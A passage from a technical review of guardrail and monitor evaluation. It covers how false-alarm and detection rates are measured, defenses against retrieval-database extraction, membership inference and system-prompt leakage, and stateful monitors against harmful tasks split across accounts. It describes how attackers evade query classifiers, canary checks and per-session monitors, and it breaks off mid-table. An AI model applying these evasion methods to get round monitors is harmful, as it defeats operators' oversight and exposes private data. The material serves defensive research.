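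Setting the threshold on Dolly also inflates the detection rate. MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 with that threshold, but only 57.0% with one set on ToxicChat. A paper could describe either result as "detection at 5% false alarms".

Benign prompts that resemble attacks are even harder to classify correctly. Shire and Kim found that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on its ordinary test set flagged about a third of benign prompts about security topics from public collections. Training on more benign prompts of this kind nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts written by the researchers, but not on the public ones. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports an even worse result for LLM Guard, a widely available security toolkit. When the benign prompts contained words typical of attacks, its injection detector caught none of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm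 rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested three guardrails on 100 harmful prompts and two sets of 100 benign ones. They took the "hard" benign prompts from a part of OR-Bench chosen because they are easily mistaken for harmful requests. These are the shares each guardrail blocked when the prompts arrived as text:

| Guardrail | Harmful | Hard benign | Ordinary benign |
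|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 10% | 1% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99% | 76% | 14% |

GuardReasoner-VL also accepts images. Given the same prompts as images, it blocked 81% of the hard benign ones and 11% of the ordinary ones. WildGuard and GuardReasoner-VL blocked 76% to 81% of the hard benign prompts in every format they accept. Llama Guard 3 blocked far fewer, but it also missed more harmful prompts.

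Neither benign column predicts a real service's false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues describe the hard set as a worst case. Their "ordinary" prompts also come from OR-Bench, which collects harmless prompts that look toxic, so false-alarm rates for everyday questions may be lower.

Researchers can also produce a false-alarm rate near zero by first removing the benign prompts that the guardrail wrongly flags. Suppose a guardrail flags 14 of 100 benign prompts. If the researchers discard those 14 and test it on the remaining 86, it will flag none of them, provided it gives the same answer each time. The reported false-alarm rate would then be 0% instead of 14%, with no change to the guardrail.

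Zhang and colleagues give an example from a study by Shi and colleagues, which tested whether altered images can make guardrails flag harmless content. Shi and colleagues kept only images that the guardrail under test had passed, and replaced accompanying prompts that caused false alarms. They reported a false-alarm rate of 0.0% to 0.4% before any alteration. The filtering suits their purpose because any later alarm must come from the alteration, but the resulting rate does not measure how often the guardrail would stop genuine users.

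### What counts as one item

An agent may call several tools to complete one task, and a single false alarm can stop the task. In Liu's test, a detector from ProtectAI flagged 30.1% of benign tool outputs, which would have blocked 69.1% of tasks. The 97 tasks averaged 3.5 outputs each. If every task had 3.5 outputs and errors were independent, about 71% of tasks would be blocked (1 − 0.699^3.5), close to the measured figure.

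However, a rate for single outputs can't always be converted in this way. PIGuard flagged almost the same share of outputs, 29.5%, but would have blocked only 59.8% of tasks, because more of its false alarms were in the same tasks. If blocked tasks are what matter to users, researchers have to count them directly.

### Overlap between training and test data

*Baszta* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Polish text, reports that a check before testing found 899 of the 900 prompts in one benchmark's test set in the classifier's training data. It leaves that benchmark out of its results.

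Training data that resembles a test can also inflate detection rates, even without exact copies. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 BIPIA examples, but none of the attacks from the half used for testing. The two halves come from the same source, and their attacks appear in the same kinds of documents. On AgentDojo, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

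Liu also tested whether knowing an attack's wording is enough. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu placed all 62 in simulated shop records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had been trained on and 55.8% of those with new ones. PIGuard's advantage on BIPIA apparently came from familiarity with the form of the whole input, which a search for copied sentences can't fully measure.

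A lower score on new data doesn't prove that a detector's training data overlapped with the old benchmark either. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's detector scored a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and zero on JBB-Behaviors, and interprets this as memorization. But JBB-Behaviors consists of plainly worded requests, and a detector for injected instructions might miss those even if it had memorized nothing. Young had the same difficulty explaining why ten guardrails did worse on new prompts.

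### Small samples and repeated runs

At low false-alarm rates, a few benign items can determine the reported detection rate. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening tools for AI systems that design genetic sequences, used 362 benign items, so a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on about four of them. *BioFirewall* warns that this threshold is unstable. Similarly, the Llama judge's confidence interval is wide because a few high-scoring benign outputs determined its threshold.

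Estimating a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 independent benign prompts. Liu used the same benign outputs to set each threshold at a 1% false-alarm rate and to test it, and acknowledges that this favors the detectors.

A confidence interval from one run can still be too narrow because it leaves out variation between runs. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated MTK's published test with 50 random seeds, which changed its stored examples, the sampled attacks and part of the detector. The seed in MTK's published code gave the best average AUC of all the runs on three models and the second best on the fourth. They don't speculate about why. When they changed only the stored examples, MTK's detection of one attack on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. They recommend reporting results for several sets of stored examples.

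### How much of the refusing a guardrail does

Researchers also disagree about whether an attack counts as a success if it gets past the guardrail but fails on the model. Shire and Kim count it as one, while Wang and colleagues report the number of successes both with and without such attacks.

Zhang and colleagues measured separately how many attacks the guardrail blocked and how many the model refused. They placed WildGuard, which reads only text, in front of two open models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. When WildGuard blocks a prompt, the user receives a fixed message and the model never answers. The researchers could therefore count blocks by looking for that exact message, and used another language model to identify refusals among the remaining responses. The guardrail's share is

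blocks / (blocks + model refusals).

They used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench for each combination of model and attack. The share depended on what WildGuard received:

| What WildGuard received | Blocks per 100 | Model refusals per 100 | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | 36–91 | 0% |
| A disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
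| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the first case, WildGuard had no access to the request. It also blocked none of the benign prompts sent as images, so the result doesn't measure how well it recognizes harm. GuardReasoner-VL, which can read images, blocked at least 98 of the 100 harmful requests. On InternVL3, the judge counted similar numbers of refusals with the two guardrails, 100 with GuardReasoner-VL and 91 with WildGuard, but GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of the 100 and WildGuard produced none of the 91.

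The second case is closest to what a working text filter would face. WildGuard blocked some attacks, and the model refused a larger number.

The third case can't happen in a real service, because the operator doesn't have the undisguised request. It can happen in a test, because benchmark files may store both versions and the test software may pass the wrong one to the guardrail. Zhang and colleagues examined four other research groups' test software and a widely used benchmark. They found that this mistake would be easy to make, but they didn't find any published results that it had inflated.

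The share doesn't show how many attacks the model would have refused without the guardrail, because a block prevents the model from answering. Researchers have to run the same attacks with no guardrail to find out. When the requests were undisguised text, WildGuard blocked all 100 with either model, so its share was 100%. Without WildGuard, only 5% of these attacks succeeded on InternVL3, compared with 45% on Pixtral. WildGuard therefore prevented nine times as many successful attacks on Pixtral as on InternVL3, even though its detection rate was the same.

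For disguised requests, the attack success rate without a guardrail was 39% to 60%. WildGuard lowered this rate by 9 to 20 percentage points when the guardrail received what the attacker sent, and by 38 to 59 points when it received the original request. The 9-point reduction was not statistically significant.

A second round of data collection gave almost the same counts, with 28 to 30 blocks for disguised requests and 98 for the originals. This is good evidence that the effect is real. But the middle figure comes from one guardrail, two models and two kinds of disguise, so it shouldn't be taken as the typical share for guardrails in general.

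### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

All these detection rates come from fixed sets of attacks. A fixed set lets researchers compare guardrails on identical prompts and repeat the test later, but the attacks don't adapt to the guardrail, whereas a real attacker can try something else after being blocked.

Suppose a guardrail catches 90% of a fixed set of adversarial prompts. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, each with the same 90% chance of detection, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An attacker who learns from each block may do better. Researchers running an adaptive test therefore have to state how many attempts the attacker gets and what feedback the attacker receives, and count success over the whole series. Many published defenses have performed worse under adaptive testing.

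Liu therefore treats the detection rates in that study as upper bounds. The false-alarm rates don't have this problem, because genuine users aren't trying to get past the guardrail, but those rates can still change when users start asking about different things.

### What a comparable report contains

A report that others can compare with their own results needs a matched false-alarm rate, a named source of benign prompts, the unit judged, confidence intervals, and the attack success rate with no guardrail. For a hypothetical pharmacy chatbot, it might read:

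- **False alarms:** The threshold was set to flag 1% of a sample of the chatbot's logged queries, after a check for attacks. On 10,000 further queries, the guardrail flagged 1.1% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 1.3%).
- **Detection:** Judging one query at a time, it flagged 62% of 500 attacks absent from its training data (58% to 66%).
- **Baseline:** The attack success rate was 31% without the guardrail and 14% with it.

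Tehabsim and colleagues also recommend a separate detection rate for each family of attack.

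## Experiments on extracting private text: verbatim requests against ordinary questions

Systems that answer from a private database allow a fairly direct comparison between attacks that look adversarial and attacks that don't, because both can target the same text. An attacker can order the assistant to copy out its documents, or can ask questions that a genuine user might ask. Guardrails that check only the query catch most of the orders but very few of the questions. Some newer defenses therefore ignore the wording and measure something else, such as how close a query is to a single stored document.

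### From a question to an answer

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe how a RAG assistant usually works. The operator first prepares the documents:

1. Software splits each document into chunks. Large chunks can bury the main point, and small ones can cut a thought in half.
2. An embedding model computes an embedding for each chunk, and the software stores these in a database.

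Suppose a patient then asks a clinic's assistant whether ibuprofen is safe with a certain blood pressure drug:

3. The embedding model computes an embedding for the question too.
4. A program called the retriever compares this embedding with the stored ones, often by cosine similarity, and selects the closest chunks.
5. A second model, the reranker, compares the question with this shortlist more carefully and keeps the best few chunks.
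6. Software combines the chunks and the question into a single prompt, usually with instructions from the operator.
7. The language model writes an answer based on the prompt and on what it learned in training.

The patient sees only the answer, but the prompt contains the chunks word for word, and the model can copy them. If a chunk comes from another patient's record, a single reply can disclose it.

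### Demands to repeat the context

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, divide a typical extraction query into two parts. One part steers the retriever toward certain documents, and the other is a command to reproduce whatever it finds. The command reveals the attack because most genuine users have little reason to ask an assistant to repeat "all the context". They want an answer and may not know that the assistant has retrieved any documents.

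Qi and colleagues tested six attacks on four collections of text, including medical conversations and company emails. In one of the defenses, a language model classified each query as malicious or not before retrieval. This filter blocked most queries from the five attacks that included a command to copy, but it was ineffective against the sixth, which relied on benign-looking queries. Qi and colleagues point out that such a filter assumes malicious intent is visible in the query.

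Leaving out the command also made the assistant leak much less of the sensitive text, because it answered the benign-looking queries in its own words. This is a problem for an attacker who wants to copy a whole book or customer database, but it matters less for membership inference, where the attacker only needs evidence that a document is there.

Operators can also detect copied text by checking the model's output. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CanaryRAG, a defense that inserts meaningless marker strings into the retrieved chunks. A model that copies a chunk word for word will usually copy the marker too, whereas an ordinary answer should not contain one.

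The software checks the answer in short blocks as the model writes it. A marker can span two blocks, so the software examines each pair of neighboring blocks and holds back the earlier one until the pair has passed. If it finds a marker, it stops the reply. In parallel, CanaryRAG sends the model a second version of the query that asks for the markers. If few of them appear in that output, something in the user's query is probably suppressing them, and the software treats this as an attack too.

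In a test on a medical assistant, the marker check alone detected 98.2% of plain extraction prompts, and both checks together detected 99.2%. Across three collections, the false-alarm rate on benign queries was 0.08% to 0.15%. The second check made a much larger difference against attackers who knew about the markers and tried to hide them, raising detection from 23% to 96% in one test and from 52% to 94% in another. Because it runs the model twice, CanaryRAG needed about 1.9 times as much computation as an unprotected system.

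These false-alarm rates are far lower than those of most guardrails that judge a query's wording, because the markers create a difference that natural traffic lacks. The method suits assistants that should never quote their sources at length. It would presumably raise more false alarms for a legal assistant that users expect to reproduce clauses exactly.

CanaryRAG isn't designed to detect extraction through ordinary questions. A normal answer also draws on the retrieved chunks, so it overlaps with them in meaning whether the user is a patient or an attacker. Xie, Zhang and colleagues write that the difference between the two "lies in intent rather than observable meaning", and they exclude membership inference from their study.

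### Questions that sound natural

In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that a GPT-4o classifier tailored to this kind of attack flagged 63% to 100% of the prompts from six earlier attacks but about 1% of natural-sounding membership-inference questions. A commercial detector flagged 5.0% of those questions, compared with 12.6% of the questions in one set of genuine medical questions.

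In that comparison, the commercial detector flags the genuine medical users more often than the attackers. If each group sent half of all queries, about 72% of the alarms would be false.

The result applies to only two detectors, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But it shows that a classifier can be very good at recognizing demands for hidden text and still offer almost no protection against someone who asks for the same information in another way.

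### Measuring closeness to one document

To find out whether a particular document is in the database, a membership inference attacker has to ask about that document, however the query is worded. If the document is there, the query should be unusually similar to it and only moderately similar to everything else.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, built a defense called Mirabel on this idea. It checks whether the highest of the similarity scores that the retriever has already calculated is too high to be a coincidence. It needs no examples of attacks and no access to the language model's internals.

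In a large database, some document will be fairly similar to any query by chance, so a fixed similarity threshold wouldn't work well. Mirabel instead calculates a threshold for each query. It assumes that the query's similarities to unrelated documents follow a normal distribution. The largest of many independent values from a normal distribution approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as the highest flood in a year.

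For a database of n documents, the threshold is

τ = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ / √(2 ln n), where c = −ln(−ln(1 − ρ)).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the query's similarities to all documents except the closest one, and ρ is the operator's target false-alarm rate. The first two terms estimate how similar the closest document would be by chance. The last term adds a margin that grows as the target rate falls.

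Suppose a query has a mean similarity of 0.30 to the documents, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the database contains 10,000 documents. With ρ at 5%, the calculation is:

1. √(2 ln 10,000) = √18.42 ≈ 4.29.
2. The expected level of the closest match is 0.30 + 0.08 × 4.29 ≈ 0.643.
3. c = −ln(−ln 0.95) ≈ 2.97, so the margin is 2.97 × 0.08 / 4.29 ≈ 0.055.
4. The threshold is 0.643 + 0.055, or about 0.70.

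Mirabel would pass a query whose closest document has a similarity of 0.62 and flag one with a similarity of 0.78. It would also identify the document the attacker is probably asking about. With the same mean and standard deviation, the threshold would rise to about 0.77 in a database of a million documents, because a larger database gives more chances for an accidental match.

Mirabel flags a query only if the target document is in the database. A question about an absent document should pass because it isn't unusually close to any stored document. This is deliberate, since the assistant can't reveal anything about a document it doesn't have.

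### Testing the bell-curve assumption

Choi and colleagues checked the assumption that the scores follow a bell curve with a standard test of normality. The test's p-value is the probability of a departure from the bell curve at least as large as the one observed if the scores were normal. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as evidence against normality. The three attacks in the table are S²MIA and MBA, whose queries include text from the target document, and IA, which uses the natural-sounding questions from Naseh and colleagues.

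| Queries | Average p-value, all documents | Average p-value, closest document removed |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.469 | 0.400 |
| MBA | 0.027 | 0.511 |
| S²MIA | 0.001 | 0.293 |
| IA | 0.012 | 0.226 |

For all three attacks, the similarity scores did not follow a bell curve until the researchers removed the closest document. This supports the idea that an attack query is unusually similar to one document, while its other scores look ordinary.

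The average p-value of 0.469 for benign queries is weaker support for the threshold, because an average can hide many individual queries that fail the test. The test also considers the whole distribution, while Mirabel's false alarms depend on the few highest scores. A set of scores can look normal overall and still have one or two high values that the bell curve wouldn't predict.

Such values can be expected in practice because a useful retriever places a good question closer to the document that answers it than chance would. Someone who asks about a rare disease may well get one close match, and Mirabel has no other information to distinguish this person from an attacker.

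### Detection results

Choi and colleagues compared Mirabel with a GPT-4o classifier that labeled queries as natural or as probing for hidden context. They used three collections of scientific and medical documents: NFCorpus, SCIDOCS and TREC-COVID. The table shows the share of queries each method flagged. The last row was calculated from the paper's reported accuracies, using the fact that each test had equal numbers of benign and attack queries.

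| Queries | GPT-4o, NFCorpus | Mirabel, NFCorpus | GPT-4o, SCIDOCS | Mirabel, SCIDOCS | GPT-4o, TREC-COVID | Mirabel, TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S²MIA | 96.0% | 100% | 97.4% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| MBA | 98.5% | 100% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 96.0% |
| IA | 0.6% | 89.5% | 1.6% | 89.4% | 0% | 62.0% |
| Benign (false alarms) | 8% | 25% | 5% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

The classifier did well against S²MIA and MBA, whose wording is unusual, and had fewer false alarms than Mirabel. It failed completely against IA. On NFCorpus it flagged the attack questions less often than genuine ones (0.6% against about 8%).

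Mirabel detected about 89% of the same questions on NFCorpus and SCIDOCS. Attack questions that look ordinary as text can therefore be very unusual for a particular database. The claim that they are statistically indistinguishable from the benign questions in this test is false when the detector can use the database as well as the text.

The drawback was a false-alarm rate of about 25% on two of the three collections, although Choi and colleagues had set ρ at 5%. The formula is, if anything, too strict, because it leaves out a correction term that still matters at these sizes. If the scores in the worked example were independent and normal, a threshold of 0.70 would flag only about 0.3% of benign queries, and a threshold of about 0.65 would keep the false-alarm rate to 5%. The high rate is more likely due to real questions often having one document that fits them especially well.

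The TREC-COVID results look better, but they rest on only 50 benign queries. Mirabel flagged none of them, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. Mirabel also missed 38% of the IA questions on this collection. Choi and colleagues argue that the missed questions were often too general to be tied to one document, so they would reveal little about it.

At a false-alarm rate of 25%, Mirabel would flag 2,500 of every 10,000 genuine questions. If the same traffic also included 100 attack questions and Mirabel flagged 90 of them, only about 3.5% of the flagged questions would be attacks, so few operators could block every question it flags.

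Later evidence is less favorable. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) reports that, in tests on the same three collections, Mirabel flagged 40% to nearly 100% of attack queries, depending on the attack and collection, and 52% to 88% of benign ones.

### Hiding the document instead of refusing

When Mirabel flags a query, it removes the closest document from the search results and lets the assistant answer from the next best ones. The attacker should then get the kind of answer the assistant would give if the document weren't in the database. Mirabel doesn't block the query because it is designed to flag only questions about documents in the database, so a refusal would reveal that the document is there.

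This reverses the roles in the theory of detection. The attacker now has to distinguish the distribution of answers about stored documents from that of answers about absent ones, while the operator wants the two to be indistinguishable.

Choi and colleagues tested this with equal numbers of stored and absent documents, so an attacker who guesses is right half the time. They compared Mirabel with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single document can change the answer much. The table shows how far the attacker's accuracy was from 50%, in percentage points, averaged over the three collections.

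| Attack | No defense | Mirabel | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| S²MIA | 14.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| MBA | 36.5 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| IA | 34.6 | 3.4 | 16.7 |

Mirabel made all three attacks substantially less effective, and did much better than differential privacy against IA. It was weakest against MBA, which was still 64% accurate on TREC-COVID.

Choi and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the attackers' scores, because an attacker's accuracy at one threshold might understate what the answers reveal. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two distributions at any threshold, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For IA, the average statistic fell from 0.710 to 0.118.

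This gap limits the attacker just as the total variation distance limits a guardrail. An attacker who sets a threshold on this score and accepts a 1% error rate on absent documents can correctly identify at most about 13% of the stored ones when the gap is 0.118, and 72% when it is 0.710. An attacker with a better way to score the answers could exceed these limits.

### The cost to ordinary users

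A false alarm means that a genuine user gets an answer based on the wrong documents, or at least not on the best one. To measure the effect, Choi and colleagues used 200 question-and-answer pairs from each of two public collections, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with part of Wikipedia as the database. When the assistant retrieved five documents per question, the results were as follows:

| | Standard RAG | Mirabel | Differential privacy |
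|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, correct answers | 27.2% | 25.3% | 3.0% |
| TriviaQA, correct answers | 73.0% | 70.0% | 25.5% |
| Natural Questions, answer among retrieved documents | 22.2% | 17.2% | – |
| TriviaQA, answer among retrieved documents | 57.5% | 51.5% | – |

Mirabel lowered the share of correct answers by two or three percentage points, while differential privacy made the assistant nearly useless on Natural Questions. Choi and colleagues say Mirabel's loss was small because benign questions usually draw on several relevant documents, so the assistant can answer without one of them.

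That is plausible for Wikipedia, but it may not hold for private records. On TriviaQA, the assistant answered 73.0% of questions correctly, but the retrieved documents could account for only 57.5%, so some answers must have come from the language model's training. That training would not cover a clinic's patients. Hiding a document also does more harm when no other document contains the same facts. A doctor who asks about one patient's allergies needs that patient's record, and the question may be similar enough to the record for Mirabel to hide it.

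The retrieval figures may therefore be a better guide than the answers. On Natural Questions, the share of questions for which the assistant retrieved a document containing the answer fell by more than a fifth. An operator could reduce the damage by exempting users who are authorized to open the record, but the access rules would then provide much of the protection.

### Linking queries to find prompt extraction

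Mirabel judges one query at a time, and its designers required it to answer each query without waiting for the next. A defense that keeps a record of earlier queries has more evidence. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which uses a session's history to detect attempts to extract the system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions to the model.

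Some attempts to extract private text ask for it verbatim, while others use many related queries, none of which is conclusive by itself. A question about an assistant's guidelines is ordinary, and so is a request for more precise wording, but a long series of variations on both suggests that someone is trying to reconstruct the assistant's instructions. AdvGuard looks for such a series in three stages.

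A classifier, which is a small fine-tuned model like those described earlier, estimates the probability that each query is an extraction attempt and immediately blocks the query if that probability exceeds 0.8.

AdvGuard builds a graph of similar queries by comparing the embedding of each new query with those of earlier queries in the session. If the most similar earlier query is close enough, AdvGuard links the two and uses their cosine similarity as the link's weight. Linked queries form groups, and each group's score is the sum of its link weights. A genuine user who asks two follow-up questions might produce a group with a score of 1.3. A series of 31 queries joined by 30 links with an average weight of 0.7 has a score of 21.

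Once a group contains 30 queries, AdvGuard applies Grubbs' test for outliers, which measures how many standard deviations the highest score lies above the average of all the groups. AdvGuard sends the outlier groups to the last stage.

**A neural network examines the pattern of links between queries.** A large group isn't necessarily malicious, because someone revising an essay also sends many similar queries. The total score can't distinguish a chain, in which each query follows from the last, from a star, in which many queries are variations on one, so the network uses both the weights and the arrangement of the links. If it classifies the group as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

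Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four published extraction attacks into three collections of real or realistic conversations, with one attack query for every nine benign ones:

| Benign conversations | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| ChatAlpaca | 99.0% | 1.2% |
| WildChat | 98.0% | 3.4% |

The detection rate hardly changed, but the false-alarm rate was 34 times as high on WildChat as on OASST1. WildChat, a log of real conversations, is probably the closest of the three to natural traffic. With the test's mix of queries, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% gives a precision of about 76%. If only one query in 1,000 were an attack, precision would fall to about 3%.

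When Nayan and colleagues removed the later stages, the classifier alone caught only 69% of attack queries on these collections. Adding the graph and the outlier test raised detection to 100%. The neural network then cut false alarms on WildChat from 6.7% to 3.2% without missing any attacks. But in tests with other collections of extraction prompts, the classifier alone caught at least 95%. How much the history adds therefore depends on how openly the attacker asks for private text.

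Nayan and colleagues also trained the neural network with each of the four attacks left out in turn, then tested it on the missing attack. It caught an average of 99.98% of these examples with no false alarms. However, all four attacks are automated tools or sets of prompts aimed at the same kind of secret, so the one left out may produce much the same pattern of links as the others.

In another experiment, two automated attacks adapted their queries to the replies they received, including AdvGuard's refusals. Without a defense, the attacks recovered the exact system prompt in 73% to 95% of cases, depending on the attack and the model. With AdvGuard, they recovered it in at most 1%. The attacks adjusted their queries to extract more text, not to avoid forming a recognizable group, so the result may not hold against an attacker who knows how AdvGuard works.

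The test streams were longer than most real sessions. Each contained more than 8,000 queries, including hundreds from attackers, which gave AdvGuard plenty of history. In a short session, the graph may never reach 30 linked queries, in which case the operator has to rely on the classifier. AdvGuard keeps a separate graph for each session, and Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who work together across accounts.

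## Experiments on harmful tasks split across conversations and accounts

AdvGuard can connect an attacker's queries only if they arrive in one session. In a decomposition attack, the attacker can send each part of a forbidden task in a new conversation or from a new account, and attackers have split real campaigns this way. Researchers have responded with stateful monitors, which are guardrails that judge a request together with earlier ones. In one large test, such a monitor caught most attacks spread over many accounts, but in another, every practical monitor failed. Much of this disagreement comes from the tests' different assumptions about attackers and genuine users.

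### What a single request can reveal

A guardrail is correct to allow a permissible request, and if it judges that request alone, it has no information about how someone will combine the answers. It can identify parts of harmful tasks better than chance only if they differ from ordinary requests in topic or wording.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared parts of questions that safety-trained models refuse with parts of questions on similar subjects that the models answer. Llama Guard 3 separated the two groups with an AUC of only 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the prompts raised the AUC to 0.76 for the split questions and 0.89 for jailbreaks. An AUC of 0.76 is too low for blocking individual requests, but weak signals from many requests by the same person could add up.

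### A benchmark for covert misuse

To test defenses against such attacks, Brown and colleagues needed questions that satisfy three conditions:

- A weak model without safety training can't answer them. Otherwise an attacker would have no reason to use a guarded model.
- A strong, safety-trained model refuses them. Otherwise the attacker could simply ask.
- Strong models that don't refuse can answer them, so the task is possible.

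The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge. They kept a rewritten question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused to respond, and two weak models nearly always got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates met these criteria, which left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

The biology questions show how little refusals help when a guardrail judges each request alone. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of them when asked directly, but a weak model got 45.3% right by splitting the questions and combining GPT-5's replies.

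### Keeping each user's most suspicious prompts

Brown and colleagues therefore tried to classify users instead of prompts. Their first version gave a language model each user's most recent queries. It worked when about half of an attacker's queries were parts of harmful tasks, but failed when most were ordinary, because the model saw only the recent ordinary queries and not the earlier evidence.

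Their second version, the buffer defense, selects prompts by how suspicious they are:

1. The fine-tuned Llama Guard scores every prompt.
2. The system keeps up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring prompts, however old they are.
3. A language model reads these prompts together, from most to least suspicious, and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful.
4. If so, the system denies the user's further requests.

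Suppose 15 of a user's 300 queries are parts of a harmful task. The last 30 queries would contain 1.5 of these parts on average. A buffer of the 30 highest-scoring queries would contain about five, if the scores for harmful and benign prompts follow bell curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.76. A model reading the buffer would therefore have over three times as much evidence as one reading the last 30 queries. But the buffer also fills with innocent prompts that happen to score high. If the user had sent 3,000 queries with the same 15 parts, the buffer would contain only about one of them.

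The buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when Llama-3-70B read the prompts, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the fine-tuned Llama Guard, a much smaller model. Finding the connection between separate prompts seems to take a more capable model than scoring them one by one. False alarms still increased sharply for all the models when attackers' histories were mostly benign.

Brown and colleagues simulated these users, giving each one between 10 and 400 queries drawn at random from pools of harmful and benign prompts. Their attacks used at most 12 requests per question, so a simulated attacker with a long history of harmful prompts would have been working on many forbidden questions at once, which would leave more evidence than pursuing a single goal.

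### Recording what each user has obtained

A history can also record what the assistant has given the user. In *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. A language model then checks the assistant's output in every session and marks any components it contains. Magnet adds these to the user's record permanently, counting each component once. It flags the user when the record contains a large enough share of the components for any one attack.

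For example, suppose an attack has five components and the threshold is 60%. One session provides components 1 and 3, a second provides 3 again, and a third provides 4. The user now has three of the five, so Magnet raises an alarm, although no session contained more than two.

Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios, using ordinary chats and failed attacks as the benign examples. They compared it with a detector that judges each session alone and one that judges a user's 20 most suspicious messages together. The counts below follow from their percentages if half of the scenarios were malicious:

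| Detector | Attacks caught (of 168) | Detection rate | False alarms (of 168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 75 | 44.6% | 3 |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 72.0% | 7 |
| Magnet | 126 | 75.0% | 6 |

The two history-based detectors caught about 50 more attacks than detection without the history, but raised three or four more false alarms. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the other history-based detector, which could easily be chance. The difference was clearer when the researchers filled the histories with copies of one session's messages. With 25 copies, the detection rate fell from 59% to 43% for the detector that keeps 20 messages, because the copies took up its limited space, and from 73% to 66% for Magnet.

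Magnet can detect only attacks whose components experts have listed, and Isak and Dressman tested it on just two kinds of harm. Like the buffer, Magnet also depends on the user's account. Each new account starts with an empty record, so spreading an attack over several accounts would defeat Magnet, as Isak and Dressman acknowledge.

### A monitor that compares accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, May 2026) presents a monitor that doesn't require knowing which accounts belong together. The monitor is designed for AI agents that write and run code, and it searches for conversations from different accounts that resemble one another and are all slightly suspicious. Four of the researchers also developed the buffer defense.

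For each new request, the monitor works as follows:

1. **Score.** A language model reads the current conversation and rates how suspicious it is, from 0 to 1. This is all that a standard monitor does, and a high enough score leads to an immediate refusal.
2. **Embed.** Another model converts the conversation into an embedding.
3. **Assign to a cluster.** The monitor compares the embedding with the center of each existing cluster of similar conversations. If the closest center is similar enough, the conversation joins that cluster and shifts its center slightly. If not, it starts a new one.
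4. **Store.** The cluster keeps its suspicious conversations, sorted by score and without duplicates.
5. **Escalate.** The monitor calls a second language model if the current score is high but below the level for refusal, or if the cluster has accumulated enough evidence. The second condition requires several earlier conversations above a minimum score, and the highest scores in the cluster must add up to more than a threshold.
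6. **Decide.** The second model reads the most suspicious conversations in the cluster together and allows or refuses the current request. Its instructions tell it to treat a pattern across several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one.

Suppose the standard monitor refuses requests that score above 0.9, and the second model reviews clusters of at least five conversations whose scores total at least 2.5. If five accounts each have one conversation that scores 0.55, all five pass the standard monitor. If those conversations land in the same cluster, their scores total 2.75, and the second model reviews them together.

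The clusters also make the monitor fast enough to run before the agent acts, because it compares each new request only with the cluster centers. Comparing every pair among 10,000 conversations takes about 50 million comparisons, which would be far too slow to repeat for each request. Few requests reach the second model, so for about 99% of traffic the delay is close to that of a standard monitor.

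### Detection in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues used 50 attack tasks based on hacking exercises, which the test policy treated as forbidden. One model split each task among agents that could not see the overall goal. The researchers then mixed the agents' conversations into recorded benign traffic, mostly from coding agents and web tasks. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, and a benign conversation as a false alarm if it contained any refusal.

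| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
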